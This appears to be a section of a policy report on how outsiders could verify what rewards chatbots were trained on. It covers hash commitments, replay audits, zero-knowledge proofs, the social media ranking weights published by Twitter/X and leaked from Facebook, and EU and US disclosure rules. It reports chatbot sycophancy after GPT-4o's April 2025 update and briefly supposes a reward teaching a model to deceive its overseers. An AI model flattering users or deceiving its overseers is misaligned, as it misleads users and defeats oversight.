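A developer could publish a reward model and a list of weights and still have trained on something else. Comparing checkpoints from before and after training might expose a false list, but the margin of error is uncertain. Cryptography can make such a disclosure harder to fake.

Of the ways to make training goals verifiable, a commitment takes the fewest resources. Before training, the developer adds a long random number to its list of weights and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a short string. It publishes the string and keeps the list and the random number private. If a court or auditor later receives both, it can recompute the string and check that it matches. Changing even one weight would produce a different string. The random number prevents outsiders from discovering the weights by hashing every plausible list until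 one matches. The developer can commit to its reward models and training data in the same way.

If OpenAI had made such a commitment for each version of GPT-4o, it could have proved later that it hadn't rewritten its records after the complaints. The commitment wouldn't have shown that the records were true, because a developer can commit to one list and train on another.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims that cover more of the process, including the versions of the data and code, the software, the main settings, the hardware, and the times and logs of the run. Each claim includes a hash that ties it to the exact model file, so nobody can attach it to another model. The proposal doesn't list reward components as a separate item, although their weights would probably be in the configuration files it covers. A signed claim could still be false, but the signature makes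 it easier to trace to its signer.

An auditor can repeat part of the training to check that the developer's records match what happened. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. The auditor picks some intervals at random, reruns the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of evidence, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addressed the question of which data a model had learned from.

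Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer used an undeclared approval reward in 5% of them. An auditor who repeats 20 intervals has about a 64% chance of catching at least one of these, and repeating 60 raises the chance to about 95%. Repeating 60 intervals takes 6% of the original computation. For a round of training like the one in Meta's heart experiment, that would be roughly 370 to 740 hours on a single H100 chip, a small expense for a large company. Sampling a frontier model's full reinforcement learning run at the same rate would cost far more.

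Reruns rarely match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small discrepancies, and might miss a reward with a very small weight. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training answers at random, so the developer must save those answers too. The auditor can then run the declared reward models on a sample of the saved answers and compare the scores with the recorded ones, which takes less computation because it requires no training. To confirm that the developer trained on those scores and nothing else, the auditor would still have to repeat some of the updates.

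To replay training, an auditor has to see the model, the data and the rewards. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly while keeping the inputs secret. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers have begun to build such proofs for training. In one system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to the data and the model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can then request further calculations, which might include the share of fine-tuning examples that came from conversations with a thumbs-up.

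The obstacle to proving how a large language model was trained is the computation required. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes proofs of every training step as generally unscalable for such models, and instead proves that a response came from a model trained on approved data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still calls proving the full process "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale", referring to the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. In its system, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model performs on them, as measured by the training objective. Producing a proof for the benchmarked operations took 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with a model of 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

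The same approach could probably prove a reward model's scores, since most reward models are adapted language models. The developer would commit to its thumbs reward model before seeing the auditor's pairs of candid and flattering answers, then prove the score of each answer. If every proof covered one answer and took 131 seconds, proving the scores for 1,000 pairs would take about three days. The public would learn how strongly the reward model favoured flattery, while the developer kept the model itself secret. The public would not learn whether the developer had used that reward model in training, because Liang and colleagues leave the training process out of the proof to save computation.

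No one appears to have produced a zero-knowledge proof for reinforcement learning of a large language model. Such a proof would have to cover an entire training run, including how the model generated each answer, the scores from every reward model, how the developer combined them, and the resulting updates. The developer would also have to show that the resulting model was the one answering users. Until such proofs become practical, anyone who wants to verify a declared reward will have to replay samples of the training, which requires an auditor whom both the developer and the public trust.

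## What outsiders did with the ranking weights of social media

The weights that two social media companies gave to user reactions have become public. On 31 March 2023, Twitter released much of the code that chooses posts for users' feeds, and separately published the weights it gave to likes, replies and other reactions. The company, which became X that July, published a newer set in August 2026. Facebook's weights were leaked. Outsiders used the numbers to work out how posts are scored and to plan promotion, and they often misread them. The best evidence of how Twitter's feed affected people came from studies that didn't use the weights.

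### How Twitter scored a post

For each candidate post, Twitter's neural network predicted how likely the user was to like it, reply to it, and so on. Twitter multiplied each probability by a preset weight and added up the results, and posts with higher totals appeared higher in the feed. Narayanan (2023) pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter had to publish the weights in a separate file because it adjusted them too often to keep them in the code.

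CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that in the first version of the file, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to was worth 75. Twitter soon revised the file, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. The figures for negative reactions come from less reliable pages. Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* (2026) gives about −74 for feedback such as "not interested", and helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives about −369 for reporting a tweet.

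The table shows how the formula scores one tweet for one user. The probabilities are illustrative and come from *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the formula. The example leaves out clicks and reports.

| Reaction | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Retweet | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5% | 0.675 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 1% | 0.75 |
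| Negative feedback | −74 | 2% | −1.48 |
| Total | | | 0.145 |

A like is by far the most probable reaction, but it adds little to the total. A 2% chance of negative feedback cancels nine-tenths of what the other reactions add. If that chance were 1%, the total would be about six times as high. With the earlier reply weight of 27, the total would be 0.82.

### What the formula left open

Twitter did not release the trained network that predicts the probabilities or the data it learned from. Narayanan accepts that releasing them would have violated users' privacy, but without them outsiders could not calculate a real tweet's score or explain why a particular person saw it. Outsiders had the same problem with Meta's heart experiment, whose weights were published without the reward model. Twitter also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, even though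 platforms increasingly demote borderline posts without telling anyone.

Even specialists disagreed about what Twitter's formula rewarded. Narayanan concluded that Twitter did not appear to use passive behaviour, such as pausing on a tweet while scrolling, and welcomed this because people pause on things they would never choose to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) included lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes among the ten predicted reactions. Both may be right if the signal required a click first, but readers can't tell whether it did from its name and weight alone.

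Other accounts of the weights were less accurate. Social Media Today (2023) reproduced a widely shared list in which likes gave a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies 1, nearly the reverse of the order in the published formula. The list may describe a different part of the system, because X's overview, *the algorithm*, names both a light ranker, which the search index uses, and a heavy ranker, which scores posts for the feed. Social Media Today also reported that coders had found the weights even though Twitter had said it was not releasing "model weights", but that term normally means the parameters of the trained network, which Twitter did keep private.

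Twitter's code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warned against assuming that this gave those tweets two to four times the audience. The effect on reach depends on competing tweets and how users respond, and only Twitter could have measured it.

### X's releases in 2026

Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in January 2026 to publish the code for a new ranking system and to update it every four weeks with notes on the changes. X published the code on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Researchers who spoke to Engadget for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the code was of little use for understanding how X works. In May the company added a version that outsiders could run, described in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), but it still did not include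 the numerical weights.

The ranking weights came out on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a report for a Russian security news site, lists many of them.

| Predicted reaction | 2023, revised | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Sharing a copied link | Not in the lists above | 20 |
| "Not interested" | About −74, with other negative feedback | −43.2 |
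| Report | About −369 | −234 |

A reply now counts as much as five reposts, down from 27 in the first file. The two sets of weights aren't directly comparable, though, because X also replaced the network that makes the predictions. The new one may estimate replies differently, so a lower weight doesn't necessarily mean that replies matter less. Outsiders can also see that X gives weight to passive viewing. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a blogger who went through the code with the help of AI, notes a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second spent on a post, so 125 predicted seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

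The table also leaves out rules that change the weights or the weighted sum. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. It raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other.

Within a day of the release, people were dividing 234 by 0.5 and claiming that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code on 14 August. The weights apply to the probability that this particular viewer will like or report the post, and do not apply to likes and reports it has already received. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so X needs a large weight for it to count at all. With X's figure, the average report term cancels less than half of the average like term:

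$$\frac{234 \times 0.001\,p}{0.5\,p} = 0.468$$

where $p$ is the probability of a like. The people who made the claim had the correct weights but no idea of the typical size of the scores. A bare list of reward weights invites the same mistake.

Marketers used the release immediately. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians what it meant for promotion with video, replies and links. In 2023, Narayanan had written that publishing such information could make the feed easier to manipulate, but that it was too early to tell whether Twitter's release would do so. He added that platforms have ways to detect manipulation and to make their rankings more resistant to it.

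Establishing that X actually runs the published code is harder. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk said in July he would invite third parties to check this. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X later said that outside researchers had independently trained and run its scoring model before the August release. That is a useful test of whether the code works, but a model the researchers trained themselves can't confirm what X's own model does. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the release, lists the live model's parameters among the omissions. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* explains that X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, to stop spammers from evading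 them.

### Facebook's leaked weights

Facebook never voluntarily published its weights, but internal documents disclosed in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, showed that from 2017 the company counted each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The company lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in 2020.

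Facebook had stopped using the weight by the time outsiders learned of it. The leak still mattered because it contained both the weight and the staff's research into its effects. From the weight alone, outsiders could have learned that Facebook rewarded posts that made people angry, but not what kind of posts those were. Twitter's release contained no comparable research.

### Audits of the feed

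Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used a browser extension to record what 463 volunteers saw on Twitter and compared it with everything posted by the accounts those volunteers followed. The share of tweets from accounts with fewer than 576 followers was about twice as high in the timelines as among all the available posts, while the share from accounts with more than 110,000 followers was about 10% lower. The researchers also found that Twitter amplified toxic and emotional tweets. The volunteers had signed up after hearing about the project, and the extension covered only desktop use, so the researchers don't claim that the results apply to all users.

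Bouchaud and colleagues did their first analysis before Twitter released anything, and they did not use the weights. The release did prompt a further test. Twitter's engineers had stressed the role of communities (clusters of accounts that follow one another), so the researchers mapped six million accounts and found that Twitter strongly favoured friends from a user's own community. The test needed data from Twitter's interface for researchers, which the company had almost entirely closed to such work by the time Narayanan wrote. He put more hope in audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which also obliges platforms to explain their recommenders' main parameters.

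Milli and colleagues needed no disclosure either. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the tweets, mixed together in random order. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses.

The tweets that Twitter's ranking chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. The political tweets it chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Users did not prefer these political tweets. This supports the worry that a system can get more reactions from people without giving them more of what they want.

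The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets that participants said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that matched the participants' existing views. Similarly, a chatbot developer that replaced clicks with considered ratings might reduce the behaviour that users dislike on reflection, but still have a chatbot that agrees with users just as much.

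These results describe the whole ranking system. Milli and colleagues could not tell, for example, how much of the anger came from the weight on replies and how much from the other weights, the predictions or the inclusion of tweets from strangers. One could guess from the published weights, since people often reply to things that annoy them, but only Twitter could test the guess, by generating the same users' feeds with a different reply weight.

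In a longer experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological to the ranked feed increased users' engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, which a list of weights could not have shown.

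### Why reward weights are harder to use

X applies its ranking weights whenever it assembles a feed, though according to JOPR it may reuse a user's scored posts for three minutes. A new weight would therefore reach users almost at once. Anyone with the predicted probabilities can also calculate how a new weight would change a post's score without training a model. In the earlier example, cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 lowers the total score from 0.145 to −0.28.

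Developers use reward weights only while training the model. Setting the weight on thumbs-ups to zero afterwards doesn't change the finished chatbot, and outsiders can't calculate what the model would have been like without that reward. Chai's app is closer to a social media feed because it chose among several answers while people were chatting. Any weights used in that choice would have described what the app was doing at the time.

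The contrast is only partial, because old ranking weights keep affecting a feed after they are changed. X's network learns from reactions to posts that earlier versions of the ranking selected, and people adjust what they post to what gets attention.

Chatbots are easier to study than personalised feeds in that a researcher can send a chatbot the same prompt thousands of times, whereas studying feeds takes hundreds of volunteers. But Milli and colleagues, like Gauthier and colleagues, could isolate the effect of ranking because Twitter let users switch to a chronological feed. Chatbot users cannot switch off a reward used in training. The equivalent of the chronological feed would be a model trained in the same way but without the approval reward, like the baseline in Meta's heart experiment, and only the developer can provide one.

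## Legal duties to disclose, and the case for confidentiality

Only developers have the records that would show how users' approval influenced a chatbot's training, and few have volunteered them. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document what their models are optimised for, but they only have to show this to a regulator that asks for it. They must also publish a summary of their training data, in which they must say whether they used data from users but need not say what they rewarded. American authorities have demanded information about chatbots' effects on users, but so far they have asked more about outputs and data than about rewards.

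### What the EU requires developers to document

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models cover the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Annex XI lists what their developers must document, including the training process, the main design choices, what the model "is designed to optimise for", and the relevance of the different parameters.

The Act does not explain what "parameters" means here. In machine learning the word usually refers to the numbers inside a trained model, but there can be billions of these, and nobody could explain the relevance of each one. The word could also cover settings such as reward weights. A developer that preferred a narrow reading could name a general aim and leave out the reward weights.

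Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, where developers describe the stages of training and what the model is designed to optimise for in a recommended 400 words, and explain their key choices in about 200 more. A list of a dozen rewards with their weights would easily fit.

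The form's sample answer is much vaguer. It describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and is then trained on "a dataset of human preferences" to align it with human values and make it more useful. A developer that followed this example would not reveal whether the preferences came from paid raters or from user feedback such as thumbs-up clicks.

Only public authorities can obtain the information in these two boxes. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request it for itself or on behalf of national authorities. It must state a legal basis and purpose, and may request only what is strictly necessary. The recipients must then protect trade secrets and other confidential business information under Article 78 of the Act. Companies that build products on the model learn from another part of the form whether the developer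 trained on user data, but not what it rewarded. Oliver and Bommasani only encourage developers to consider publishing some of the information.

Developers that sign this chapter commit to updating the form when a new version of a model brings relevant changes, and to keeping old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a developer added a thumbs reward to an existing model today, the AI Office could compare the forms from before and after the change to confirm that the reward was new, provided the developer had named its rewards both times.

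The Office may never be able to do this for GPT-4o's April 2025 update. OpenAI withdrew the update before the documentation duties took effect in August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market when those duties began.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as signatories of the Code. It does not list Meta, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still meet the Act's documentation requirements, but they have to show that they comply in another way.

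### What developers say in their public summaries

The template for the separate public summary, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers data from every stage of training, including post-training. Under "User data", developers answer yes or no to whether they trained on users' interactions with this model and whether they trained on data from their other products. If the answer is yes, they describe the products in general terms. Datasets labelled by people and human-generated data from reinforcement learning belong under "Other sources of data". The template has no field for rewards, their weights, or what the developer did with users' clicks.

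The Commission deliberately left out such details to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". It also does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of data sources. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, and a list of rewards would not tell a novelist whether a model learned from her books. But the Commission also wants researchers to be able to evaluate a model's limitations and risks, and for that the rewards can matter as much as the data.

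The large developers' answers are brief. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Muse Spark, and Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Did the developer train on users' interactions? | What it discloses about ratings or preferences |
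|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Yes, with this model and with other products | It used "preference data" in reinforcement learning, and may train on chats that users report with thumbs and feedback buttons |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Not with this model, but yes with products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Nothing |
| Gemini 3 Pro family (Google) | Yes, including chats with Gemini Apps | It used "human-preference data" in post-training |
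| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes, with this model and with other products | It lists "ratings" among its ways of curating data |

None of the four companies discloses whether users' approval served as a reward. Anthropic comes closest, since it mentions both thumbs buttons and preference data, but it doesn't say whether the preferences came from users, paid raters or both. The template puts datasets that people labelled for the developer under "Other sources of data", but Anthropic's answer there mentions only physical texts it had acquired. It may have counted bought preference data among the private datasets it obtained from third parties, which it describes only as covering "diverse domains and content types".

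OpenAI dated the summary 2 September 2026, the day before it put Astra on the EU market, so when it answered "No" it had had little chance to train on the public's conversations with that model. But OpenAI also writes that the summary's disclosures about training data apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. The "No" would therefore become wrong if OpenAI trained an update on users' reactions to Astra, as it did with GPT-4o in April 2025. The Commission requires developers to update a summary every six months when they train on new data, or sooner if the new data calls for a materially significant change. OpenAI released and withdrew the April 2025 update in less than a week, so today it could release and withdraw a similar one between two versions of the summary.

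OpenAI discloses in its summary that it generated training data for Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It says that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had the goblin habit, and that it found such habits can pass to a new model through an older model's answers. A researcher who found an odd habit in Astra would therefore know which earlier models to test for it.

Meta answered "No" when asked about other sources of data, yet it describes its data as "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel". If these vendors or employees rated the model's answers, the template seems to require a "Yes". Meta's voluntary paper on heart reactions discloses far more about user feedback than this mandatory summary does.

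Developers have also been slow to publish. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that there were still no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or the newest Mistral models. The Commission wants each summary online by the time the model reaches the EU market. Gemini 3 Pro reached that market in November 2025, but Google dated the first version of its summary 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, although OpenAI had launched the model by the end of April.

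The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that they were very hard to find and usually not detailed enough to act on. It accused most developers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later included 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believed still lacked one. Those 46 include several of IBM's Granite models, even though IBM scored highest in Stanford's transparency index. The list is based on a preliminary analysis, and the lab may have missed some summaries.

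| Model | AIAL's grade for transparency | AIAL's grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |

The French developer Pleias received an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries, so the template does allow informative answers. But the grades cover training data, so a summary could get top marks without describing any of the rewards used in training.

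### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If a summary is missing or inadequate, it can request corrections and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied.

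The Office would have to use other powers to learn about rewards. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which could include reward weights. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts, and request technical access, which can include source code. A developer that answers a request with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, so misstating its rewards to the Commission would be riskier than doing so in a blog post.

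The Commission does not appear to have announced any request for information about what a chatbot is rewarded for. It could have made one privately, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it has not. To make such a request, it would have to decide that the information was necessary for its supervision. A model does not breach the AI Act merely by flattering people, and a developer could argue that the AI Office did not need the exact weights.

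### What platforms must explain about their feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more of social media platforms. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, which anyone can read. They must name at least the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees, and give the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options users have to change the parameters.

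Platforms don't have to publish numbers, so a platform could comply by writing that it ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to reply, because replies show interest. This is less than X published in August 2026, but more than any large chatbot developer must publish about its rewards.

Article 27 would not normally apply to a chatbot that answers people in private, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at its users' request. Lawmakers could still write a similar rule for chatbots. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to name the main rewards for GPT-4o and explain which counted most and why. That would probably have clarified what it meant by its "primary reward signal" without revealing any weights.

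### American orders, letters and state laws

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC used its power to study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked, among other things, how the companies make money from user engagement, how they generate responses, and how they test for harm, especially to children, before and after release.

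The topics the FTC announced do not single out training rewards, but a full explanation of how a company generates responses and profits from engagement could include them. The public may wait a long time to find out. The FTC's study of AI partnerships, which used the same power, took about a year, while one on social media and video streaming took from December 2020 to September 2024. The law bars the FTC from publishing companies' trade secrets, but a report could describe an industry practice, such as rewarding models for return visits, without giving any one company's weights.

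In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They called for independent audits, incident-reporting procedures, and warnings to users who had received harmful outputs of this kind. They also wanted outside evaluators to be able to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. A letter does not create new legal duties, though it can signal which companies the signatories may sue.

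These requests concern how a model behaves, and a company could meet most of them without disclosing which rewards it used in training. Audits like these might have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update, but they could not have traced it to a single reward.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, covering matters such as the sources and types of data, any personal information, and whether they used synthetic data. The required topics do not include rewards. On a web page that covers much the same topics without naming the law, Meta lists "people's interactions with AI at Meta features" among its sources. Meta says labels on the data "might show things like" sentiment, safety or "human ratings", but doesn't say whether the humans were users or paid workers. It also doesn't say when it first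 used the data, explaining that it adds new data all the time. Readers can't tell from the page whether Meta has trained Meta AI on users' heart reactions, or since when.

California's newer law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much they use outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Flattery that harms many people separately, over months of conversation, would not fit this definition. A developer would have to discuss a training reward only if it affected a catastrophic risk, for instance by teaching a model to deceive the people who oversee it.

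### The case for secrecy

Developers' main legal argument is that training methods are trade secrets. The European Commission's template shows that it accepts much of this argument. xAI went further in December 2025, when it sued California over AB 2013, arguing that even the dataset summaries the law requires would force it to give up trade secrets.

The argument for confidentiality is stronger for some details than for others. A developer may have spent millions of dollars on training runs to find a mixture of rewards that works, and a competitor could save money by copying it. But the competitor would also need the reward models, the prompts, the scale of each score and the training algorithm. Without these, the weights in that mixture are of little use to the public or a competitor, though the competitor's engineers could probably infer more from them than the public could. The names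 of the rewards are even less useful to a competitor, and OpenAI and xAI have already published several of theirs.

A published list of training settings should carry a date and model version, because the settings change often and an undated list would soon mislead readers. These changes give developers little reason to publish nothing, since they need a record of the settings to run the training, and Twitter published its ranking weights even though it adjusted them often.

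Privacy is a good reason to withhold the feedback itself. Narayanan accepted it as a reason for Twitter to withhold its data and trained network, and chatbot conversations can be far more personal than likes. Some may come from people who opted out of training. Anthropic's terms from September 2025, for example, allow it to process content that such users report through feedback, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. A reward model trained on these conversations might also reveal something about them. A list of names and weights contains no personal data, so these concerns don't apply to it.

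Publishing how heavily each kind of feedback counts could also encourage manipulation. Narayanan raised this concern about Twitter's feed, and X still withholds some of its systems to keep spammers from evading them. Researchers showed in 2025 that malicious user feedback can alter a model's behaviour. If a developer disclosed that thumbs ratings counted heavily, organised users would know their votes might matter.

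Such users can already see the feedback buttons, however, and OpenAI has said publicly that it trained on the votes. Knowing how a developer detects suspicious votes would help them more, and the developer could keep that secret while publishing the weights. Manipulation would also work more slowly than it does on a feed, because votes for a chatbot have no effect until the developer trains on them. The risk of manipulation is a better argument for withholding exact, current weights than for hiding that a company rewards user approval.

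### The case for publicity

In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists argue for outside checks. Erie Meyer, Stephanie Nguyen, Laura Edelson and Jonathan Mayer had worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the FTC and the Justice Department. They point out that OpenAI published only high-level summaries of how it would correct GPT-4o's sycophancy and did not arrange for anyone to verify them. They want to know, among other things, what specific changes OpenAI made to the model and its training data after the rollback, and what tests it used to check that those changes worked.

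Their brief also shows experts having to guess. Under a heading about the cause, the technologists write that OpenAI "applied heavier weights on user satisfaction metrics", though OpenAI had not disclosed any weight before or after the update. They may be right, but they could not have known it from the posts they cite.

When a company publishes its numbers, others can correct its claims. Han and colleagues gave all their weights, so any reader can work out that hearts made up less of Meta's training than the 10% and 30% they stated. A confidential report to a regulator might have contained the same error, but far fewer people could have noticed it.

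Publishing the weights also leads to new misunderstandings, such as the claim that one report on X cancels 468 likes. X had to correct this claim by explaining how rare reports are. This is a reason to publish the scale of the scores along with the weights.

Courts are a partial exception, since plaintiffs can demand a company's records even if the public has not seen them. But plaintiffs have to know what to request, and judges can order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential. Adam Raine's parents could tell when OpenAI changed its published rules on self-harm, but not whether or when it changed its training rewards. With a dated list of rewards, plaintiffs could check which ones were used to train the version of the model a user talked to. A list showing that the thumbs reward was not used for that version could also help OpenAI defend itself.

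### Options between secrecy and full publication

The AI Act already provides for confidential access. A regulator or its appointed experts could examine exact weights, reward models and checkpoints, then publish a conclusion, such as whether user approval had a large effect. This protects trade secrets and lets specialists examine material that would be meaningless to the public or unsafe to publish. But everyone else has to trust the regulator to request the right records and understand them. A 400-word description would not be enough for such a review, so the AI Office would have to use its power to demand more.

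A developer could also publish the names of its reward components with a range for each one's influence. The Model Documentation Form takes a similar approach to model size. The AI Office gets the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion.

Ranges have to be narrow enough to distinguish models. In the public summaries, developers choose among three ranges for the amount of training text, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all chose the highest, "more than 10 trillion tokens". A developer could report whether each reward accounted for less than 5%, 5–15% or more than 15% of the total influence on training. Meta's two runs with hearts would then have fallen into different ranges. The ranges would have to describe each reward's influence after rescaling, because a raw weight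 means little without the scale of the scores.

Delayed publication would eventually let outsiders see the exact figures. Facebook's leaked weights helped people understand how its feed had worked, even though some were out of date by then. A delay of a year or two would make the weights less useful to competitors and to people who want to manipulate a current model, but publication would come too late to help people using that model now. A developer could also be tempted to alter the record before releasing it, unless it had published a cryptographic commitment to the original list before training.

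Delayed disclosure would work particularly well for GPT-4o. The update that OpenAI withdrew is almost a year and a half old, and the company planned to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A competitor would gain little from the model's reward weights unless OpenAI still trains its models in much the same way. If it does, current users would also have a reason to want the weights disclosed.
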